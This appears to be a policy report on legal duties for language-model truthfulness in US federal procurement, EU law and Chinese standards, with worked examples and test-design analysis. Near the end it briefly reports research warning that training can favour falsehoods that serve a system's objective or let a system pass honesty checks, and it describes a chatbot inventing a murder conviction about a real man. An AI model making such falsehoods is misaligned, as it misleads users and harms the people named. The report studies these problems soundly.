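Congress is still debating tests for catastrophic risks, but federal agencies must already ask suppliers for language models that answer truthfully. This requirement began as a presidential order in July 2025, then became instructions from the White House budget office that December and a standard contract clause in October 2026. By then, the demand that models be truthful had become a requirement that suppliers make reasonable efforts. The order's principles, the instructions and the clause name no benchmark and set no pass mark.

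### What the order means by "truth-seeking"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It lays down two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy, and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, quotes both. The first, "truth-seeking", has three parts:

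- A model must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis.
- It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.
- It must acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", prohibits models that manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

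The first part of truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful, but only when it is asked for facts or analysis. A model that writes a false press statement at an official's request might not breach this requirement, although the statement would count as a lie on the MASK honesty test.

The part about uncertainty covers only gaps in the available evidence, not gaps in what the model has learned. While officials are still counting the dead after an earthquake, a model's answer has to mention that the toll is uncertain. The year of NIST's founding is well documented, so this part doesn't require a model that guesses the year to disclose that it is guessing. A wrong guess would breach the first part and a lucky one would breach nothing, although a good calibration test would catch both.

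The order also binds only agencies, so a supplier has a duty only when an agency writes one into a contract. The budget office had to explain how to do that.

### What the budget office told agencies to ask for

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Since that date, every new solicitation or order for a language model has had to include contract terms on compliance with the two principles. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

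The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there too. It also exempts models that an agency gets under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It doesn't cover agencies' work on general testing standards either, so it doesn't instruct NIST to build a truthfulness benchmark.

For each purchase, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

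1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model card or a similar summary of the model, its training and its risks
3. guides that help staff use the product properly
4. a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles.

None of these has to contain an accuracy score. Model cards often include benchmark results, but the developer chooses which ones. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how much better that choice can make a model look.

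An agency can ask for more if its planned use requires it, for example if the public will use the model. It may ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, or what the model's standing instructions are for cases where reliable information is missing. It may also ask for the vendor's benchmark scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy", with results on ambiguous questions compared with results on straightforward ones. Vought says an agency will sometimes need scores in several languages.

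This is the closest the memorandum comes to a truthfulness test, and it is optional. It also doesn't define honesty, so one vendor could submit a MASK score and another a result like Amsterdam's, and an agency would learn very little by comparing them.

A benchmark score could still decide who wins a contract, because the memorandum lets agencies compare bids using what vendors disclose, provided they state this in the solicitation. An agency could, for example, award 20 of 100 points for accuracy on a benchmark it names. A vendor might then lose the contract because its model had a mediocre score, even though the model hadn't failed any requirement.

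After the sale, the main sanction is termination. Agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified problem. A single false answer is not supposed to be enough. The label may also matter under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. The Business Software Alliance (2026), the software industry's trade group, raised that risk when it objected to how the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed to implement the memorandum.

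M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The executive order would remain in force, and terms in contracts that agencies have already signed presumably would too.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

A clause in GSA's standard contracts can affect a large part of the federal market. GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June. The final text took effect on 19 October. The main changes for truthfulness were:

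| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | "Ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure it for accuracy |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

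The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* copied the truth-seeking principle almost word for word but required only "commercial efforts" to meet it. The draft didn't define that phrase, so a supplier could probably have met this requirement by doing what careful companies do for their private customers.

The June draft removed those words, so a reseller could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to the practices of the company that made the model. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) calls this the one area where the June draft was stricter.

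Suppose a model answers 10,000 factual questions from agency staff and gets 200 wrong. Under "ensure", each error is arguably a breach, but under "reasonable efforts" the errors are only evidence, and the agency has to show that the supplier did too little to prevent them. The final clause therefore governs how a supplier works, much as a doctor has to take proper care but doesn't have to cure every patient. It doesn't impose a strict duty to be truthful or a duty to pass a test.

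The wording of the duty changed too. The order requires models to be "truthful in responding" to factual prompts. The final clause, as quoted in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, tells suppliers to build a model "to respond" to such prompts and to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It omits the word "truthful", which looks like an editing mistake. A supplier's lawyer would notice the omission, but the practical difference is probably small because the clause still mentions accuracy.

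The sentence ends by stating that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency could argue that this second "must" makes the duty absolute, so reasonable efforts are not enough. GSA more likely meant acknowledging uncertainty as another aim of the contractor's efforts, since the model, not the contractor, answers the questions.

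GSA also removed the ban on partisan judgments and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. Suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, told Will that there was a limit to how much GSA could change, because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. An agency could therefore decide that the order bars it from buying a model even if the supplier has met every term of the clause.

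The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It overrides conflicting commercial terms. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that takes effect without the usual rulemaking. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

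### Industry's objections and GSA's response

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Unbiased AI Principles were among their complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The simplest objection was that nobody could comply. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that language models are "inherently probabilistic" and that no one can guarantee factual accuracy. The test results support this, since even the model with the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's difficult questions gets about 12% wrong. Taken literally, "ensure" would probably have put every supplier in breach within a day. The alliance asked for "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA adopted the phrase without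 "commercially". The omission may allow an agency to argue that ordinary market practice isn't good enough for some uses, such as a benefits office.

A second objection was that the clause put the duty on the wrong company. Many federal contractors put someone else's model into a product and cannot change the model's training data or weights. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that a contractor could configure everything correctly and still be liable for how the underlying model behaves. The coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, wanted contractors to be liable only for problems caused by their own actions or omissions.

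GSA partly addressed this objection. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but need only use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The duty to "design, train, and configure" still mostly describes a developer's work. For a reseller, reasonable efforts presumably mean choosing a decent model, giving it sensible instructions and checking its answers.

Suppliers also objected to secret tests. Both drafts let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks. The March draft did not require the government to disclose them, and the June draft required disclosure only if the government used the results to justify action against the supplier, as Pullin and colleagues explain. The Business Software Alliance replied that companies can't build a product to a specification they can't see. It asked for public benchmarks, advance notice and a limit on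 how often the government could test. It also said that many contractors have no tool for agencies to run such tests automatically.

Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, but the June compromise would have kept the questions secret only until the first dispute. An agency could reduce the damage by keeping several sets of questions and disclosing only the set it relied on.

The last group of objections concerned what happens after a failure. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that the draft set no deadline for the fix and didn't define "failure to remediate". The coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. It also objected that bidders couldn't price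 the risk while the draft left the cap on removal costs blank for the contracting officer to fill in. GSA replaced the blank with the 25% limit.

Some commenters still had a different concern about the final text, that officials could use words such as "objectivity" and "ideological" to push a political line.

### Tests, suspension and the seven-day notice

The final clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It doesn't require agencies to run these assessments, and an agency that does can choose its own questions, grader and standard.

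The March draft specified that the government would test the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That is the right thing to test, but it makes a result for one agency's chatbot weak evidence about another's, even if both run on the same model.

The right to suspend use became broader in the final version, against the general trend. In both drafts, suspension lasted until the supplier had dealt with the performance issues. The final version lets the government suspend use "at any time", and the quoted sentence doesn't require a performance issue. This is the agency's strongest practical tool because it doesn't depend on a definition of truth.

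Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially degrades the "truthfulness of outputs" or the model's performance, or that increases bias or weakens safeguards. For a developer that updates its model several times a year, this could matter more than the general duty. But the clause gives no measure of truthfulness, and the answer can depend on which one the supplier uses. Here are invented results for a chatbot on 100 questions, before and after an update:

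| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| After | 80 | 4 | 16 |

Factual accuracy has fallen by eight points, but truthfulness has improved, because the model now makes a third as many false statements. The supplier therefore does not have to give notice of the update on truthfulness grounds. A cautious supplier would report it anyway, because the clause also covers degraded performance.

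Two kinds of decline could go unreported. In both drafts, the seven days for reporting a change ran from the day the supplier identified it, so a supplier that didn't rerun its tests after an update would have had little to report. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that contractors who only resell a model can't see what its developer changes. The rule also covers only changes to the model, which can become less accurate without one. If Congress moves a tax deadline and nobody updates the chatbot, its answers about the deadline will be false even though the product hasn't changed.

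### Other departments, and the agreement on USAi

GSA's clause is one of several ways to carry out M-26-04, since every agency had to update its own purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued a letter in May 2026, and the Pentagon issued contract templates in October. The memorandum lets each agency decide how much evidence it needs, so one department could require accuracy scores for a model that another buys based on its model card.

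M-26-04 covers the military departments but not their national security systems, so an office chatbot at the Pentagon has to meet the requirement, but a model inside an intelligence system might not have to. The Pentagon also buys through GSA's contracts. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the defence authorisation act for 2026 will stop the Pentagon from imposing a clause on subcontractors who supply commercial products, unless the clause is on a list that the Pentagon has yet to publish. On a Pentagon order under a GSA contract, the main contractor could therefore have to make reasonable efforts while the company that trained the model had no obligation to the government. GSA has since limited its subcontractor rules to subcontractors that handle government data, which reduces the conflict with the act but doesn't remove it.

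Agencies need tests before they can use their right to test AI models. In March 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, agreed to help GSA design evaluations for USAi, the government's shared platform for AI models. Shared evaluations could save each agency from writing its own questions, give suppliers one test instead of dozens, and let measurement specialists choose the settings and calculate the uncertainty. If agencies then began to prefer models that scored well on the platform, the scores could determine sales before any rule made the test compulsory.

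No published truthfulness test appears to have followed. That is only weak evidence that no test exists, because the government may be keeping one secret. But a secret test would be no use to suppliers who want to comply or to buyers outside the government.

### What happens after a false answer

Suppose a federal tax agency buys a chatbot for its helpline staff under a $2 million order that includes the final clause. An employee asks when a partnership has to file its annual return. The chatbot replies "15 April" with no sign of doubt, and the employee passes this on to callers. The deadline for most partnerships is 15 March. A caller complains, and the employee reports the answer through the channel that M-26-04 requires.

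The agency can suspend the chatbot that afternoon. The clause doesn't require the agency to show that the supplier did anything wrong, or even that the answer was false.

The agency then needs to find the cause. The supplier has a good defence if the chatbot took the date from an outdated document the agency supplied, or if the agency ignored the supplier's advice on configuring the product. If the chatbot had the right document and misread it, or invented the date from memory, the supplier has more to explain. The agency can ask for the supplier's testing methods and other documentation.

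The agency can also run its own test. Say it asks the chatbot 500 questions from its call records and 30 answers are wrong, an error rate of 6% with a margin of error of about ±2 points. The agency now knows that the error wasn't isolated, but the clause contains no figure to compare with 6%. The most useful comparison would be with the supplier's own claims or an earlier version of the product.

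To prove a breach of the main duty, the agency has to show that the supplier's efforts were unreasonable. Good evidence would be that the supplier released the chatbot even though it kept confusing the deadlines for partnerships and individuals in an internal test. The case would be much weaker, even though the answer would be just as false, if the supplier had tested the chatbot on tax questions, told it to check the agency's documents before answering, and corrected the mistake within a week.

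A breach of the notice duty may be easier to prove, because the agency doesn't have to judge how carefully the supplier trained the model. Suppose the supplier updated the model in November, recorded a rise in wrong answers from 2% to 6%, and told the agency nothing for a month. The agency needs only the dates, the two error rates, and an argument that the change was material.

If the supplier refuses to fix the problem, the agency can try to terminate the order for cause. If the supplier challenges that decision, the agency normally has to prove the default. Contracts for commercial products usually let the government end an order for its own convenience too, without alleging fault, if it pays for the work already done. A court that finds a termination for cause unjustified normally treats it as a termination for convenience. An agency with weak evidence would therefore be sensible to terminate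 for convenience from the start, or not renew.

Suppose removing the chatbot and moving the staff to another product costs $700,000. After a valid termination for cause, the supplier would have to pay up to 25% of the $2 million order, or $500,000, and the agency would pay the other $200,000. After a termination for convenience, the agency would probably have to pay the whole $700,000. The caller who filed a month late gets nothing from the clause in either case, because the contract is between the supplier and the government.

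## Accuracy duties in European and Chinese law

The American purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The European Union and China have accuracy requirements in laws that also cover products for private customers. Neither makes compliance depend on a score for factual accuracy. China uses a 90% pass mark, but on a test that mostly measures other things.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

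The AI Act's accuracy rule covers "high-risk" systems. Most of these help make decisions about people, for example in hiring, education, credit or policing, or form part of a regulated product such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

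Having millions of users does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk. The rule would cover a system that decides who qualifies for a welfare benefit, but probably not a tax authority's chatbot that explains filing deadlines, even if both ran on the same model.

Article 15 sets no figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Unlike a fixed pass mark, the required level can therefore rise as systems improve without a change in the law, but a provider can't know in advance exactly how accurate its system has to be. A compliance checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among items that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes-or-no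 check.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the level. Suppose two systems each screen 10,000 benefit applications, of which 9,000 come from eligible people:

| | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 500 | 94% |
| System B | 500 | 100 | 94% |

Both providers could truthfully declare 94% accuracy, but System B wrongly refuses 5.6% of eligible people and System A only 1.1%. Article 15 calls for the "relevant" metrics, so an authority could object to a declaration that gave only the overall figure. The authority would still have to decide whether a 5.6% wrongful refusal rate is appropriate for a benefits office.

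Article 15 requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks. It doesn't require anyone to use those benchmarks, though an authority could cite a respected one as evidence of the state of the art.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the product, and national authorities can check afterwards. The maximum fine for breaching Article 15 is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. For a large company, the higher amount applies.

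### The unfinished standard and the later start date

A harmonised standard is supposed to make "appropriate" more concrete. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists the draft's comment period as having closed on 6 January 2026, and its entry shows no citation in the Official Journal.

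CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the draft, have tried to speed up the work. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, they aimed to deliver the AI Act standards by the end of 2026 and decided to allow drafts that pass their first vote to be published directly. No final version of the accuracy standard seems to have been published.

Even the finished standard may not set a minimum score. ISS describes the draft's requirements as high-level and "horizontal", meaning they apply across different kinds of systems. A single minimum would make little sense for both a medical scanner and software that ranks job applicants. The standard is more likely to set out how providers should choose a metric, test against it and justify the result. A provider could then gain the presumption by following this process, much as Texas gives companies a defence for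 following NIST's framework.

The duty itself doesn't apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
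- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems on the market before the relevant date. The act generally applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities' systems have a separate final deadline.

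### General-purpose models

The accuracy duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties, and the main ones on evaluation are in Articles 53 and 55. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists accuracy and evaluation side by side among the act's requirements.

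Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested its model, including the evaluation results. It must give this documentation to the authorities on request, and must tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. Hallucination is an obvious limitation to mention, but the article doesn't require developers to report a hallucination rate or use a particular benchmark. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from most of these duties unless the model falls under Article 55.

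Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods and deliberately attack them to find and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories always to assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

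Ordinary factual accuracy isn't one of them. The act's preamble mentions the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk, so a developer may have to consider falsehoods that could cause large-scale harm. Still, a developer could probably satisfy Article 55 without measuring how often its model gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

Companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model must meet Article 15 themselves, but the model's developer, whose training determines much of the system's accuracy, has no matching duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. American resellers complained of a similar problem with GSA's contract clause. The European builder at least has a right to information about the model's limitations and can test the finished system on its intended task.

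### False statements about named people

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date since 2018, before ChatGPT was released. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purpose for which they use it.

The rule protects living people from false information about themselves. It doesn't cover errors such as a wrong date for NIST's founding or a wrong tax deadline. A good average score doesn't excuse an individual error. If a chatbot describes 99.9% of a million people correctly, it still gives false information about the other 1,000, and any of them can complain.

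Two complaints from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, show how this works with chatbots. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but that would also block accurate information. Birthdays are the kind of patternless fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" would have avoided the problem.

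The second, far more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that all of this was invented, although the reply correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

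OpenAI warns in its terms that output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb (2025) argues in the complaint that this warning amounts to admitting that the company can't comply with the accuracy principle. That goes a little too far, since the law requires only reasonable steps, but a warning doesn't correct errors. A task force of European data protection authorities reached a similar view in May 2024. It found OpenAI's transparency measures helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports. The task force called its conclusions preliminary and didn't say what error rate would be sufficient.

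### Why the complaints have produced no ruling

More than two years after the first complaint, no European authority seems to have made a final decision that is still in force on whether ChatGPT's false statements breach the accuracy principle. Jurisdiction explains much of the delay. OpenAI opened an Irish company in February 2024, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority for cross-border cases. The Austrian authority tried to settle noyb's birth-date complaint, then concluded that it didn't have sole jurisdiction. The complaint reached a case-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and was still pending that December. The Holmen case also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

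Italy got furthest. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, partly because some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, according to the authority's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It lifted the restriction on conditions that included ways for people to have their data corrected or erased (Chiara, 2025). The emergency order therefore did more for accuracy within a few weeks than the later proceedings, which have gone on for years.

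In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations. Accounts differ on whether inaccuracy was one of them. Chiara and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) includes inaccuracy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists findings on the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, but not accuracy.

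The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026 because it found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The court did not examine the alleged breaches, so the ruling does not establish whether the complaints about ChatGPT were justified. *Establish, Then Escape*, on the European Law Blog, calls the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and suggests that the question might go to the EU's Court of Justice.

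The Irish authority must also decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime novel starring a neighbour, readers won't take the murder in it as fact. Holmen has a strong case that the statement about him is personal data, because he asked a factual question and got an answer that mixed real details about his family with an invented crime.

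Correcting the error is a further problem. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in a separate dispute about access to data, said it has no index of its training data by person. The company can search for an email address, but this won't find every mention of its owner. Even a full index would not have helped Holmen if no document contained the murder story. OpenAI would have to change the model's output by retraining it, filtering its answers or having it look people up. ChatGPT has since gained web search, which noyb accepts may make a repeat less likely. A regulator could test that by asking about Holmen many times, with search on and off, but no rule sets how many correct answers would be enough.

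Accuracy doesn't look like a priority in the Irish regulator's advisory work. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. This is only weak evidence of how the commission will handle the two complaints, because its supervision is separate from its formal inquiries. If it finds a breach, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

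### China's duty to improve accuracy

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Although interim, the measures are binding on companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

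The draft published that April required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final text replaced that with a duty to make an effort, much as GSA's clause later changed from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts".

Article 4 also bans several kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power and false and harmful information, and providers must uphold "core socialist values". The standard that regulators use to apply the measures treats the duty to improve accuracy very differently from the political prohibitions.

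### How a recommended standard controls market access

That standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, and *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it that way, so a company doesn't break the law simply by departing from it. It gains practical force through a chain of other rules:

1. The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This covers many public chatbots.
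2. The standard's introduction says that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation for those services.
3. A provider tests its service against the standard and uses the results in its application.
4. Without a completed filing, the provider can't lawfully offer the service to the public.

A company could in theory show that its service is safe in some other way, but one that wants approval has little reason to argue with the regulator over the method. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft as a supporting document that gave the measures more specific and practical requirements.

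This makes the filing very different from CAICT's voluntary certificates. It resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that most European providers will assess themselves and then sell, while a Chinese provider has to get through the filing before selling.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains the full standard. Companies that must satisfy its test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft it alongside universities and government bodies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models.

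### What the 90% pass mark measures

The standard lists 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers that testers sample must contain none of them. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
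| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 2% |

The provider can divide the remaining 870 questions as it likes. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the answers. They also draw at least 1,000 questions and judge the answers by technical means, such as keyword filters and classification models. The service must score at least 90% in both tests.

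Only three of the 31 risks concern false or unhelpful answers in general. One is "false and harmful information", which the standard lists among the violations of socialist values. The other two apply only to sensitive services such as medical or financial information. They cover content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and content that can't help the user. At the minimum numbers, these three risks account for 90 questions, or 4.5% of the bank. A model could fail all 90, pass everything else and score about 95.5%. If it instead failed the 400 questions on socialist values, it would score about 80% and fail the test.

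The standard treats the two subjects differently at earlier stages too:

| | Factual errors | Political and other prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | No limit on ordinary errors | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Batches of examples that people have labelled to teach the model tasks | Label the batch again | Discard the batch |
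| Model's answers | Use technical measures to reduce errors | Keep at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |

The standard does not set a score that providers must reach to meet the duty to reduce errors. The assessor checks that the provider's documents include accuracy requirements and that its technical plans include measures to improve accuracy. A provider with sensible measures could satisfy this part of the standard whether its hallucination rate was 3% or 30%.

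"Mainstream perception" is also an odd measure of truth. If enough people believed the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains, it might conform to mainstream perception while contradicting scientific knowledge, and the standard doesn't specify which should prevail. Accuracy can also count against a model on political subjects. One of the 31 risks is content that harms "the national image", with no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of the 1989 killings could fail the Chinese test.

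### The rule against refusing too much

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that refused every question would score 100% on the main test. The standard therefore adds two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and geography. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

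This is better designed than CAISI's narrative test in one respect, since a model can't get a perfect result by refusing to answer. But the second sample measures only whether the model refuses. An invented date for a Tang dynasty battle counts as an answer, while a strict tester might count an admission that the model doesn't know the date as a refusal. A provider close to the 5% limit would then have a reason to train its model to guess, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise in ordinary benchmarks.

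The 90% minimum is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Under the appendix, a service that misses any of these rates is still "non-compliant" on output safety.

Because every provider builds its own question bank, one provider's 93% can't be compared with another's 96%. Providers must also update the questions at least once a month, so even one provider's scores aren't strictly comparable over time. The standard has no rule for statistical uncertainty. A model that produces acceptable answers exactly 90% of the time has about an even chance of passing on a sample of 1,000 questions, and a slightly worse one could pass by luck.

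### The European and Chinese rules compared

| | Duty | Metric | Threshold | Tester | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy in high-risk systems | The provider chooses and declares it | None in the text | Usually the provider | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Document tests, and evaluate systemic risks in the most capable models | None for factual accuracy | None | The developer, though the Commission can also evaluate | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
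| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate | None | None | A data protection authority investigates | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| China's 2023 measures | Effective measures to improve accuracy | None | None | Regulators supervise | An order to correct or suspend the service |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Output free of 31 listed risks | Share of acceptable answers | 90% | The provider, with regulators or outside testers using the same standard | No filing, so no lawful public launch |

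Suppose a public chatbot gives the wrong deadline for partnership tax returns, as in the American example. In the EU, the chatbot probably isn't high-risk and the answer isn't about a named person, so the error would not obviously breach either accuracy rule. In China, the provider must have measures to reduce such errors, but this one is hardly a gross contradiction of scientific knowledge and would probably not affect the 90% score.

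An invented murder conviction would have a larger effect in both Europe and China. In China, the answer would count as defamation, one of the 31 risks. If it came up in the provider's test, it would be one failure in a sample of 1,000, and a model can pass with 100 failures. The person named could sue, but the model would stay on the market. Under the GDPR, that person could file a complaint over the one answer, but a decision can take years.

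## Arguments for and against binding truthfulness tests

Neither the United States, the European Union nor China makes a general truthfulness score a condition of selling a language model. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. False statements by widely used models cause serious harm.
2. Developers bear too little of the cost of that harm, so they do too little to prevent it.
3. Testers can measure truthfulness well enough for a legal decision to depend on the result.
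4. A compulsory test would make models more truthful at an acceptable cost.

Someone could accept all four and still oppose a test if a milder measure would work just as well. Two academic papers supply much of the argument, although neither proposes a simple pass mark.

### Negligent falsehoods and careless speech

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published before ChatGPT's release, warns that training could favour falsehoods that help an AI system achieve its objective. A chatbot trained to increase sales, for example, could learn to make false claims that sell products, even if nobody at the company intended this.

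"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Nobody would have to prove that the model intended to deceive or that anyone was harmed. The standard is truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a system trained to pass honesty checks could come to believe useful falsehoods.

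A certifier could test a system against the standard before release, and an adjudicator could judge particular statements that people challenged afterwards. Compulsory certification would come close to a required minimum score. But Evans and colleagues want experiments in narrow fields first, because a badly designed scheme could have serious consequences.

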